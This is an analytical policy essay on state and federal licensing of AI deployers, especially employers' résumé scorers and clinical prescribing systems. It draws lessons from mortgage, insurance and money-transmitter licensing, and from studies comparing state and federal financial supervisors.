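In medicine, some people would go further and license the AI itself. In 2025 Bressman and colleagues asked in *JAMA Internal Medicine* whether clinical AI should be licensed as practitioners are. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced the same year, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the Food and Drug Administration authorized the system and the state permitted it to prescribe. This division of federal and state authority resembles the one proposed for AI in general.

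Utah has tried something similar without a new kind of license. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily relax state rules for a company that tests AI under agreed conditions. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded controlled substances. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one.

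The trial period is the part most worth copying. Like a new doctor's supervised years, it produces evidence about the actual use before the system works alone. But 250 cases can miss rare errors. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there is about a 78 percent chance (0.999²⁵⁰) that 250 reviews will contain no such mistake. A state would need many more reviews, or continued sampling afterward, to detect errors that rare.

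A state cannot discipline software as it would a doctor, because software has no career to lose and cannot pay a fine. Unlike individual doctors, all copies of a model can make the same mistake, so suspending the model could interrupt care for thousands of patients on the same day. A developer can also change the model overnight, and the state's original assessment may then no longer apply. Even a license for clinical AI therefore needs a responsible company that can answer questions, compensate patients and arrange for doctors to take over.

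Broader proposals to license AI tend to target developers. *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2024) proposes making high-risk systems unlawful by default until the developer justifies them. An employer's own choices, such as how many résumés a person reads, would need separate rules.

### Licensing advice and the First Amendment

A license to score résumés regulates how an employer chooses people, which is conduct. A license to run a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice is harder to defend under the First Amendment, because the service consists of words. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices California required in pregnancy clinics, the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. States may still require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about their services, and may regulate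 professional conduct that involves speech incidentally.

Appeals courts have since had to decide which licenses regulate conduct. In *Vizaline v. Tracy* (2020), the Fifth Circuit revived a suit by a company whose software turned written property descriptions into maps, which Mississippi regarded as unlicensed surveying. But the Eleventh Circuit let Florida require a health coach who sold nutrition advice to have a dietitian's license, and the Fourth Circuit let North Carolina require a drone operator who wanted to sell maps to have a surveyor's license. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with a licensed counselor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to talk therapy. A state therefore cannot assume that putting rules about advice in a licensing law protects them from First Amendment challenges.

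The safest license covers an act with legal effect, such as renewing a prescription. A pharmacist dispenses medicine because of the renewal, so a state can regulate the renewal much as it regulates a doctor's prescription. Explaining what a cholesterol drug does is much closer to ordinary speech. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act regulates how operators describe their chatbots, forbidding them to represent the output as equivalent to licensed professional services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Chatbots can still discuss medicine under that rule.

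Requiring a license before someone speaks can also be a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would probably allow government approval of AI model releases as an administrative form of prior restraint, which faces a less severe test than a direct ban on publishing. Their argument concerns developers, but it suggests precautions for licensing deployers too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a court. A licensing agency should therefore have written criteria and a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the applicant should be able to go to court, which is safer than granting the license automatically.

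Notices to job applicants raise fewer problems because they can state a plain fact, such as "Software ranked your application." An employer could dispute a notice that the software "may be racist," so that wording would invite a challenge.

### Exemptions

The 2024 Colorado act excused some small deployers from risk programs, impact assessments and general notices. To qualify, according to IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act*, a deployer had to have fewer than 50 full-time employees, not train the system on its own data, limit the system to the uses already disclosed, and give consumers the developer's impact assessment. The new law has no exemption for small businesses, the National Law Review reports, though its requirements are lighter for everyone.

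The old conditions are a good start for a license. A small employer that uses a scorer exactly as the seller intended adds little risk, and a regulator can find most of what it needs in the seller's documents. Such an employer could register and skip the application. It should still tell applicants about the software and let them ask for a person, because losing a job harms an applicant just as much when the employer is small. An employer that fine-tunes the scorer on its own past hiring should lose the exemption, since only the employer knows what those records contain.

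Colorado also exempts several kinds of business that already have a regulator, though that regulator does not always examine how they use AI. An insurer complies with the new law if it is subject to a state statute on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms. That is reasonable because the insurance commissioner examines the same activity. The 2024 act's exemption for banks also required existing guidance or rules to cover their use of high-risk systems.

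The case for the health exemption is weaker. Most of the new law does not apply to hospitals and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, except when they make employment decisions. But privacy rules do not address whether triage software sends the wrong patients home. These organizations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and a fuller disclosure if the technology decides who gets financial assistance.

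States can oversee AI use through licenses they already issue, as they do in insurance. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an organization of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin that about half the states have since issued. It calls for insurers to keep a written program for governing AI, check outside vendors and seek contract terms that let them audit those vendors. It also lists the records an examiner may request. The bulletin is guidance and creates no new license, but the regulators who examine those records can already discipline insurers. States could add similar conditions to bank charters and to the licenses of nurses and lenders instead of requiring a second license.

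### What the applicant can prove and what the developer must supply

The application has to include information from both the employer and the developer, and the new Colorado law covers only part of what a license would need from the developer.

| Question for the license | What the employer can show | What the developer must supply | Does Colorado's new law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system suitable for this job? | A trial on its own applications | Intended uses, harmful uses and known limits | Yes |
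| Does it reject some groups more often? | Results among its own applicants | Results of earlier tests, by group | No |
| Can the employer explain a rejection? | How it combined the score with other evidence | The main factors behind the score | Partly, as far as notices and human review need it |
| What did the system learn from? | Nothing, unless it added its own data | Categories of training data | Yes, as far as the developer knows |
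| Will the system work the same way next year? | A repeat of the trial after each major change | Notice of the change in advance | Only notice "within a reasonable time" |

For a simple trial, the employer can run the scorer on last year's applications and compare the results by group. If the software would have advanced 60 of 200 men (30 percent) and 40 of 200 women (20 percent), the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.67. Under a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The state could then ask the employer to explain the gap, change the cutoff or have a person read the rejected applications.

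The agency should use a failed comparison to decide what to investigate, not as automatic grounds for refusal. The difference might reflect a job requirement, and with only 20 applicants it could easily be chance. Last year's hires are also a poor standard for judging who deserved an interview, because the employer may have discriminated when choosing them.

Employers with no past applications on which to test the software could get a six-month provisional license, on condition that a person reads every application the software rejects. This review is expensive, but it protects applicants in the meantime and gives the employer a record to use when it seeks a full license.

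The employer should also have to explain the results. Under Colorado's August draft, a deployer that could not explain how the software had influenced a decision would have broken the rules, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). In the draft's example of an adequate explanation, an employer told a rejected candidate that it had given the software's score the same weight as interviewers' scores. A license would require the employer to show, before it rejected anyone, that it could give such an explanation.

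The case for other common entry conditions is weaker. Among mortgage brokers, stricter financial requirements were associated with more expensive loans, and there is little evidence for requiring courses and tests. A large bond would mainly exclude small employers. Training makes more sense for the people who will review the software's decisions, if it covers the particular system.

Incumbents may still try to shape the license conditions. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. An AI licensing board made up of large employers and established software companies might likewise require tests that only its members could afford. The officials who grant AI licenses should work for the state,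 and industry should advise them in public.

### The gap around general-purpose models

Colorado requires a developer to give deployers documents only if it marketed, configured, contracted or otherwise supplied the system for consequential decisions. An employer that pastes résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking may have all the duties of a deployer, even though the company that made the chatbot does not have to give it any documents.

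A developer cannot test its model for every use a customer might invent, and a duty to do so could push developers to forbid useful ones. An employer using AI for hiring should have to choose a product that comes with documentation or test it itself. But the developer should not be able to avoid the duty by banning hiring decisions in its terms of use while marketing the model to employers.

A federal rule could make developers supply the documents without requiring any particular design:

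> A developer that offers an AI system for decisions about individuals, or knowingly supports a customer's use of it for such decisions, shall tell the customer the system's intended uses, its known limits, and the main factors that affect its output. The developer shall also provide test results for the intended uses, including results by group if available. It shall give the customer 30 days' notice of any change likely to affect the results, except an urgent repair, which it shall report at once.

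The test results are the main addition to Colorado's list. The words "if available" spare developers from collecting race and sex data only for this purpose, but they also let a developer avoid disclosing bad results by not testing. Congress could narrow that loophole by requiring developers to test for differences between groups in systems sold specifically for hiring, lending or housing. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle, because an employer needs error rates and known failures, not the source code or model weights.

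If federal law imposed this duty, a developer could prepare one set of documents for the whole country, and states could require employers to obtain and use them.

### Duties after the license and grounds for losing it

The license would keep most of the duties Colorado places on deployers, including notice, explanations, correction of data and keeping records for three years. It would also require a yearly report of results by group and a prompt report of any serious failure, much as the 2024 act would have required deployers to report discrimination.

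Human review needs the most careful wording. Colorado's reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and have access to the underlying evidence and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must not simply defer to the software. But the employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The final rules let a company weigh possible harm, cost, technical feasibility and the supply of qualified staff, and require specific evidence if it refuses, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

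Review on request may take less staff time than employers fear. If software rejected 10,000 applicants in a year, 5 percent of them asked for review and each review took 15 minutes, the employer would need 125 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. If 50 percent asked, it would need 1,250 hours. A license could require employers to review every request up to a certain number, and let the agency approve reviewing only a sample above that.

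An employer should repeat its trial after a major update, before relying on the new version. Colorado defines such an update as one likely to materially affect the system's results or intended use, and excludes cosmetic changes and minor repairs. The definition works well for a license, but notice "within a reasonable time" could arrive after the new version has rejected hundreds of people. The federal clause therefore specifies 30 days.

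Colorado's main enforcement tool, a lawsuit by the attorney general, is slow. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before suing if a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. An employer that rejects 100 applicants a week could reject more than 800 in that time. The license should let an agency act sooner if the employer lied in its application, ignored a condition, refused to hand over records or kept using a system after learning that it caused serious harm.

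An emergency suspension can come before a hearing, but the hearing must follow soon. The Supreme Court required this in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), after New York suspended a racehorse trainer's license. Mark and Scher similarly advise regulators to define what an approval entitles its holder to and when that right begins. The agency should suspend the particular use before it acts against the whole license. An employer that loses its résumé scorer can still use AI to schedule interviews and can hire people by hand, and officials are more likely to use a suspension power that is limited in this way. A hospital may need a few days to replace a system safely, so its application should include a plan for working without it.

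### Integrators, hosts and auditors

Few of the other companies in the supply chain need a license. Colorado treats a company that sells a covered scoring product as a developer, even if someone else trained the model inside it. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the October draft of the state's rules gave integrators and outside providers a role in passing on information but left the deployer's duties with the company making the decision. An integrator could register each product with the state and file its documents once, so that a hundred employers could refer to the same file. A host or reseller would only have to pass documents along and keep a list of customers to warn if something went wrong.

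Auditors are different because other people rely on their findings. Illinois requires the auditors of frontier developers to be expert and independent, but does not license them. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would publish the list and take complaints. SB 813, from the same session, would originally have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and certified developers would have gained a defense in some injury lawsuits. Virginia's HB 797 is a similar proposal for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that would check developers with a government's approval.

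Whether a state registers or approves auditors should depend on what the audit does. If an employer hires an auditor for advice, registration is enough. If an audit protects a company from lawsuits or satisfies a license condition, the state should approve the auditor and be able to withdraw its approval. Even then, the audited company would still choose and pay its auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities paid officially recognized credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to securities that later failed. Officials would therefore also need to recheck a sample of audits, as the federal accounting oversight board has done for auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal.

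The federal FRONTIER Act would license the auditors of frontier developers, so a state has little reason to license the same firms for the same work. It could license the auditors of deployers, who do a quite different job. For example, an auditor who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons may know nothing about hiring nurses.

### What belongs in the federal minimum

Congress should set the parts of the license that a state inclined to regulate weakly would be tempted to leave empty: the kinds of decision that need a license, the definition of real human review, the employer's trial, the records the employer keeps, and the agency's power to refuse and suspend licenses. If Congress didn't define human review, for example, a state could exempt every employer that had someone click "approve" on a list of rejections.

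States could set the fees, add other uses and ask for more frequent reports. They could also decide, within a federal limit, when a small business may register instead of applying. Nobody has evidence yet for the right limit, whether it is based on the number of employees or the number of decisions. If the limit were set by regulation, officials could change it after the first few years of applications, while the applicant's right to notice and a human review would stay in the statute.

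## Avoiding fifty separate applications

Even if every state licensed deployers under the same federal minimum standards, a company that hires in thirty states would need thirty licenses. Each agency could ask the same questions on a different form and review the answers on its own schedule. State regulators of mortgages, insurance and payments have worked on this problem for decades, and they have made more progress on sharing paperwork than on sharing licensing decisions.

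### What a state gives up

States can coordinate to four degrees, which would work as follows for an employer with a résumé scorer.

| Degree | What the employer does | What a state gives up | What a state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | Fills in one application and sends it to every state | Its own paperwork | Its own standards and decision |
| Common test | Runs one trial of the scorer, by a method every state accepts | Its choice of what to test | The decision, and any requirements beyond the test |
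| Reciprocity | Goes through a full review at home and a short one elsewhere | Its own inquiry into most of the application | A license of its own, which it can suspend, and the fee |
| One license valid everywhere | Applies once | Its say over who may start | Its laws on conduct, and any power to exclude offenders that the states agree on |

A state gives up very little by adopting a common application form. Reciprocity requires it to trust another agency's work. If a single license is valid in every participating state, each state has to trust the most careless agency in the group, because companies may be able to choose where they apply.

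### One record and many licenses

Mortgage originators use a common application form and take a common test, but states don't recognize each other's licenses. State regulators launched NMLS, their shared licensing system, with seven states in January 2008, almost seven months before the SAFE Act gave it a role in federal law. By the end of 2025, all 50 states used it to license mortgage companies and originators, according to the Virginia Bureau of Financial Institutions' *Report on the 2025 Operations of the State Regulatory Registry LLC* (2026). CSBS, the state bank supervisors' association, owns the system through a nonprofit company whose eight managers are all state regulators.

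An originator in Ohio who also wants to lend in Indiana creates one record with one identifying number. It holds her work history, background check, courses and test result. She selects the two states and pays each one's fee. Both agencies read the same record, but each can ask for anything else its own law requires, and each decides for itself whether to license her. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* states that NMLS "does not grant or deny licenses". If Indiana later disciplines her, Ohio's regulator can see the action, and so can borrowers, through a public website that had more than six million visitors in 2025.

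A single set of questions on state law has replaced the test's separate parts for each state, so an originator who moves into a new state doesn't have to take another exam. The drawback is that no state can require her to know its own statutes. The Virginia Bureau of Financial Institutions reports that just under half of the 25,159 people who took the test for the first time in 2025 failed.

NMLS has spread beyond mortgages to money transmission, consumer lending and debt collection. According to CSBS, 67 state and territorial regulators use it for 98 kinds of financial business. In 2025 more than 34,700 companies held a state license through the system, and more than 550,000 people held a license or, if they worked for banks, a registration. Users pay for it, and the operator did not raise its processing fees between 2008 and March 2025.

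The system lets companies avoid retyping the same information, but they still need a separate license from each state. CSBS counted more than 850,000 state mortgage licenses due for renewal in a single year. In *RegFi Episode 64*, from a podcast by the law firm Orrick, former Maryland regulator Jedd Bellman explains that the documents a company must file still depend on each state's policies.

### Insurance agents and the 29-state threshold

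Congress tried to go further with insurance agents. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 gave states three years to adopt uniform licensing rules or accept each other's licenses. If fewer than 29 states did so, federal law would displace some state licensing rules, and a new body, the National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers (NARAB), could license agents across state lines.

The states chose reciprocity, and GAO's *Insurance Reciprocity And Uniformity* (2009) lists the requirements. A state had to license an agent from another reciprocal state once she sent a request, the application she had filed in her home state, proof of good standing there and the fee. It also had to accept her home state's continuing education, and it could not add requirements that restricted agents because of where they lived.

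In September 2002, two months before the deadline, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) certified that 35 states qualified. The certification ended the threat of a national body, although the NAIC's members were the regulators who stood to lose power to that body. ThinkAdvisor (2002), a trade publication, noted that California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, which had nearly 30 percent of the market, had not acted. Congress had based its threshold on the number of states, so the states that mattered most to an insurance agency operating nationally could stay out without penalty. The SAFE Act avoided this problem by judging each state separately.

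By March 2009 the association had certified 47 jurisdictions, and California, Florida, New York and Washington remained outside. GAO found that only 17 states ran full criminal history checks with fingerprints. Some of these states refused to accept licenses from states without such checks, since that would have let in unchecked agents. Fingerprint checks had turned up convictions that applicants had left off their forms. States also defined the types of insurance differently, and insurance regulators had no systematic way to search the disciplinary records of banking and securities regulators.

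CIAB, the brokers' trade group, agreed in *Insurance Producer Licensing from NARAB* (2017) that the states had met the 1999 threshold, but called uniform requirements "unreachable". It noted that the commissioners' first president had promised uniform rules in 1871.

A new version of the uniform application went live in every jurisdiction on April 9, 2026, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Producer Licensing (D) Task Force* (2026), and the electronic system behind it handles about 28,000 licensing transactions a day. But states still define "conviction" differently when someone with a criminal record asks for permission to work in insurance. Of the 33 jurisdictions that had replied to a survey described in the same minutes, about half counted sealed records and the rest did not. An applicant with a sealed record can therefore give two states the same facts and need permission in only one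 of them.

In January 2015 Congress created NARAB, the national body it had previously only threatened to create. Agents licensed in their home state could join NARAB and then sell the same types of insurance in any other state by paying that state's fee. But the law put NARAB under a 13-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that by July 2016 President Obama had nominated ten people and the Senate had acted on none of them. Bartlett (2024), in *NARAB at 25*, writes that the first Trump administration received a list of names but never began the background checks. President Biden had nominated nobody by mid-2024, according to NAIFA, a trade group for insurance advisers.

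PolicyRisk's *§6754 Board of Directors* shows that the board's legal basis was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026. Nearly twelve years after the law passed, however, no board is known to have taken office, and NARAB is not known to have admitted any agents. Few people seem to have opposed NARAB openly, but neither the White House nor the Senate found time to give it the attention it needed, and the law provided no other way for it to start. An AI statute could let an existing registry do the work until a board is in place.

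### Money transmitters and their model law

A company that moves money for customers, such as Western Union, needs a license in every state except Montana, according to the law firm Cooley (2023). No federal law has pressed states to accept each other's decisions on these licenses. Seymour argues that each additional state's licensing regime adds substantial cost and little social benefit for online companies.

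In 2021 CSBS finished a model law, the Money Transmission Modernization Act, to bring the rules closer together. It sets common requirements for a company's net worth, its surety bond and the safe assets it must hold against customers' money. Twenty-seven states had enacted it by the end of 2025, and in November 2026 CSBS counted 31 that had enacted it "in full or in part".

The association also claims that companies licensed in at least one adopting state account for 99 percent of reported money transmission. That figure counts these companies' business in every state, so it doesn't measure how much money transmission the model covers. If a company has a license in Georgia, which has adopted the model, the figure includes its business in Florida, which has its own rules. Almost any national company will have a license in at least one adopting state.

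Several differences remain in 2026:

- **Some states have not adopted the model.** Vixio's *Interactive Map*, from a compliance company, lists Delaware, Florida and Idaho among them. Florida has its own quarterly report, which it expanded in July 2026 to cover virtual currency and gold and silver coins, according to FS Vector's *Licensing Insights*.
- **Others have adopted only parts of it.** Connecticut took provisions on who counts as controlling a company. The 2025 laws in Mississippi, Colorado and Virginia all left out a provision of the model, as the National Law Review noted.
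- **States interpret the same words differently.** Two states could have identical net worth rules and disagree on whether a company's stablecoins count toward the total, so that it qualifies in one and falls short in the other. CSBS issued guidance on that question and on leases in May 2026, which FS Vector's *CSBS Issues MTMA Guidance on Stablecoins and ROU Leases* (2026) describes.

Cooley's *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains Elusive* (2024) reported that states had adopted the act "to varying degrees." CSBS now acknowledges that uneven adoption and interpretation affect how examiners apply the law. It has set up a process for answering questions but does not promise an official answer to each one.

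The states have made more progress by sharing work than by aligning statutes. In 2025, thirty-one states took part in a joint licensing agreement, though New York and Florida did not. One state reviews the parts of an application that all of them need, such as the business plan and the owners' backgrounds, and the others check only their own extra requirements. States also examine large companies together. CSBS says that for companies operating in at least 40 states, repeat examinations have fallen from more than 40 percent of the total to 5 percent. CSBS lobbies to preserve state authority, so it has an interest in that figure, but the drop is large. Bellman, who supports joint examinations, says on Orrick's podcast that many examiners still "just come in and want to do their own exam".

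### Compacts for doctors, nurses and insurance products

An interstate compact is a contract between states that each legislature enacts as law. It binds its members more firmly than a model law does, because no legislature can change the terms on its own.

Under the interstate compact for physicians, a doctor's main state verifies her credentials once, and the other member states she chooses then quickly issue their own licenses. She still pays for and renews each one. A nurse in the nurses' compact instead gets a single license that is valid in every member state. She must follow the law of the state where the patient is, and that state can bar her from practicing there. Since 2018, the nurses' compact has required fingerprint checks for every new multistate license, a safeguard that insurance reciprocity lacked. About 40 states belong to each compact, but California and New York had joined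 neither by 2025.

Under an interstate insurance compact, a joint commission approves certain life insurance policies, annuities and similar products once, and companies can then sell them in all the member states. GAO counted 34 members in March 2009. California and Florida had stayed out because, according to industry officials, their own standards were stricter.

Interstate compacts would be poorly suited to technical AI standards, since changing the text means going back to every member state's legislature. They could work for procedure, such as which state reviews an application first. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to some compacts, and Congress could remove any doubt about whether a licensing compact needs consent by giving it in the AI statute.

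### A design for AI deployers

Most employers hire in one state and need only a simple form. Coordination matters to employers that operate in many states, and even more to integrators, whose products may appear in hundreds of customers' applications.

To avoid fifty separate applications, states should accept each other's findings on anything that doesn't vary by state, but each should decide for itself whether the employer may use the software. The company's ownership, its record with other regulators and its software's documentation are the same in Ohio and Texas, so one agency can check them for everyone. A common method for the employer's trial would also let agencies compare results. But the trial should use local applicants where there are enough of them, and each state should decide whether the employer has enough trained people there to review rejections.

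A single license valid in every state would be simpler, but it would give states the same reason to weaken their rules that Seymour sees in the chartering of financial technology companies. For those companies, he proposes making consumer protection federal and leaving states to compete over matters such as company governance. If the federal minimum for AI proves strong in practice, a single license would be less risky, and states could adopt one later.

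States should not let companies choose which state reviews them. The home state could be the one where the employer screened the most applicants in the previous year. If an employer headquartered in Delaware screened 300 people there and 4,000 in Texas, Texas would review it. An integrator has no obvious home state, so the states could assign its product files by rotation.

Congress cannot order states to cooperate, but it can make cooperation part of the minimum that keeps the federal backstop away:

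> To meet the minimum standards under this Act, a State shall accept the common application. It shall accept another State's findings on an applicant's identity, ownership, disciplinary record and product documents, unless it has evidence that a finding is wrong or that the other State did not investigate. It may examine for itself how the applicant will use the system in the State. It shall decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, and the applicant may sue if it does not.

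The states would also need a shared registry. NMLS tracks people and companies from state to state, but an AI registry would have to track software too. Suppose Ohio finds that version 4 of a résumé scorer rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment. Other states would need to know which of their own licensees use version 4, so the registry would have to list the software and version each employer uses, as well as the employer's name.

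| Record | Who files it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The company, its owners and the manager responsible for the system | Deployer or integrator | Public, except personal details |
| Each product and version, the model inside it and the dates of major changes | Integrator | Public |
| Intended uses, known limits and test results | Developer or integrator | Regulators and licensed customers |
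| Where the deployer uses the product, for which decisions, and its trial results by group | Deployer | Uses public; full results for regulators |
| Licenses, conditions, refusals and suspensions in each state | State agency | Public |
| Serious failures and complaints under investigation | Deployer and state agency | Regulators until an agency reaches a finding |

The registry should not hold résumés or other records about individual applicants. Regulators can ask the employer for those, and a central store would be an obvious target for theft. Companies also need a quick way to correct mistakes, because a false entry would hurt them in every state at once. Impersonation is another risk. At the August 2026 meeting of the NAIC task force, a speaker from an anti-fraud coalition asked regulators to protect insurance agents from criminals who use their stolen identities to get licenses in other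 states. A registry that many agencies trust makes a stolen identity more valuable, so it should verify who is filing each time an account changes hands or is used to apply in a new state.

States do not need to build all of this before they start. NMLS opened with seven states, and it already holds the records of mortgage lenders and other financial companies that will deploy AI. It is less clear whether it should also hold the records of hospitals and employers, because bank regulators run it and would have to share control with labor and health agencies.

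### Signs that the arrangement is failing

Local additions to the common form are the easiest failure to spot. One extra question is harmless, but if thirty states each added five, a national employer would have 150 more answers to prepare and keep current. The registry could publish every state's additions and the reason for each. In 2009, an NAIC working group of insurance regulators similarly classified 13 licensing practices as compatible with reciprocity and 10 as incompatible. A similar list for AI licensing should also cover definitions, because the dispute over "conviction" arose under a form that every state had accepted.

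Average processing times for each agency can hide delays for companies that need many licenses. Suppose each of 30 agencies has a 90 percent chance of deciding within 60 days, and their delays are unrelated. The chance that all 30 decide on time is only about 4 percent (0.9³⁰), so a company that wants one system nationwide will nearly always still be waiting for at least one decision after 60 days. The registry should therefore report how long applicants wait for their last license as well as how long each agency takes.

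If other states kept suspending systems whose paperwork a home state's agency had checked, or if companies began moving their hiring offices to that state before applying, the agency might be too lenient, and its reviews would deserve a closer look. Random rechecks would find careless work sooner. Accreditation could also help. CSBS accredits state agencies every five years, after a self-assessment and a review by former regulators. Bellman recalls on Orrick's podcast that accreditation gave a mortgage agency a presumption that its system met the SAFE Act. Five years is too long between reviews for AI, where an agency could lose its only two technical experts in a month. Other states should be able to stop relying on an agency's findings while it replaces lost experts, but only if they publish their evidence. Otherwise, a state that disliked sharing reviews could use this power to bring back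 its own full application.

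## Supervision and enforcement shared by two governments

A state that accepts another agency's findings, or shares supervision with the federal government, depends on how the other agency applies the rules as well as on the rules themselves. Two studies in finance measured how much the choice of supervisor matters. One compared state and federal examiners at the same banks, and the other followed investment advisers whose supervisor changed while their legal duties stayed the same.

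### The same bank under two examiners

State-chartered banks have a state and a federal supervisor, in some cases the Federal Reserve. The two levels are usually hard to compare because banks choose their charters, and a weak bank may pick the supervisor it expects to be lenient. To spare healthy banks two examinations in the same year, the 1994 Riegle Act let state and federal examiners take turns, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 for small ones. This happened to solve the comparison problem.

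Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners' ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Because the calendar determined who examined each bank, neither group should have systematically examined banks in worse condition. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk, then give it an overall rating.

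Federal examiners issued 62 percent of the downgrades, and 69 percent of those that left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, although their lending grew at the same rate. Some banks began adjusting their books in the six months before federal examiners arrived.

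The researchers tested three explanations for the states' leniency:

- **Concern for the local economy.** When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50 percent wider. State examiners apparently hesitated to be hard on local lenders in bad times.
- **Lack of resources.** The gap was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. In the version published in 2014, Agarwal and colleagues say that resources explain the gap only "to some extent".
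- **Corruption.** Measures of state corruption did not predict leniency, and states whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were stricter. The evidence on job changes is weak, because the researchers also treated such moves as a sign of skilled staff.

Leniency was associated with worse outcomes. States with wider gaps had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of their federal rescue money. At individual banks, a gap one standard deviation wider predicted a 40 percent higher chance of becoming a "problem bank". However, a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so this outcome is based on the same ratings as the gap. Agarwal and colleagues concede that these patterns do not prove leniency caused the failures, and that the best failure rate is not zero.

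State regulators disputed the research. CSBS sent the researchers comments on a working paper in March 2012, and regulators complained that two of the four authors then worked for Federal Reserve banks. That concern is reasonable because the study compares the Federal Reserve with the states. But the rotation makes the difference in ratings hard to dismiss, though it does not show which rating was right.

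The rotation also made supervision more lenient overall. Before it, state and federal examiners both oversaw these banks continuously. Once the examiners began taking turns, the banks received better ratings, spent less and reported fewer bad loans compared with similar banks outside the program. Taking turns could save money in AI supervision too, but state and federal regulators should jointly review systems that could cause serious injury.

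### Investment advisers who changed supervisors

Congress divided securities regulation between the federal government and the states in the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. Previously, a company might need approval from each state where it sold shares, in addition to federal review. The act ended state review of exchange-listed shares, mutual funds and some private offerings. States continued to review many smaller offerings and could still prosecute fraud in any offering.

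The act divided investment advisers by size. Those managing at least $25 million registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and smaller ones registered with their states. The Dodd-Frank Act later moved most advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million to the states, partly to free the SEC to oversee hedge funds. State regulators had long wanted that authority back. The transfer took effect in 2012, except in New York, which did not examine advisers, and Wyoming, which did not regulate them. Advisers everywhere still had a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first.

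Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared 2,089 firms that moved to state oversight with 4,683 that stayed with the SEC and managed less than $1 billion. In an average year from 2009 to 2014, about 1.07 percent of the individual advisers at these firms received a client complaint. After the transfer, the rate at the firms that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent. Complaints alleging at least $100,000 in losses rose by a larger percentage. The result held when the researchers compared the transferred firms only with similarly sized firms in New York and Wyoming.

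The increase in complaints does not seem to have come from state regulators being better at helping clients notice bad advice. It was larger in states with fewer staff per adviser, almost absent in the quarter of states whose regulators' budgets had grown most, and occurred mainly among advisers working more than 50 miles from the state regulator. Regulators also seemed less likely to discipline an adviser at a transferred firm after a complaint, though that result was only marginally significant.

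As Charoenwong and colleagues acknowledge, part of the difference may come from better federal supervision instead of worse state supervision, because the SEC had fewer firms to watch after the transfer. They also argue that the $100 million threshold was unrelated to advisers' quality, partly because they believe Congress had used it in 1996, but the threshold was then $25 million. Complaint rates before 2012 support the comparison better, since they followed similar trends in both groups.

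State agencies collected more registration fees after the transfer, but most did not get bigger budgets, because the states controlled the money. An AI licensing law should therefore let the agency keep its fees and should require a minimum ratio of qualified staff to licensees. The bank study also found that examiners were lenient because they worried about jobs, which more money would not change. An Ohio official who reviews the résumé scorer used by the state's largest employer may have the same worry, so federal officials should recheck some of those reviews, especially during a recession.

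### Who may enforce a federal rule

Congress can reserve enforcement of the federal law to a federal agency or let state attorneys general enforce it too. If it allows both, it has to decide how to keep them from interfering with each other.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the federal agency sues | One interpretation and one penalty | Nobody enforces the law if the agency stops |
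| States may sue, without notifying anyone | More enforcers | Conflicting cases and repeated penalties |
| States may sue after giving notice, and the agency may join the case | More enforcers, with a federal voice in each case | Takes staff at both levels |

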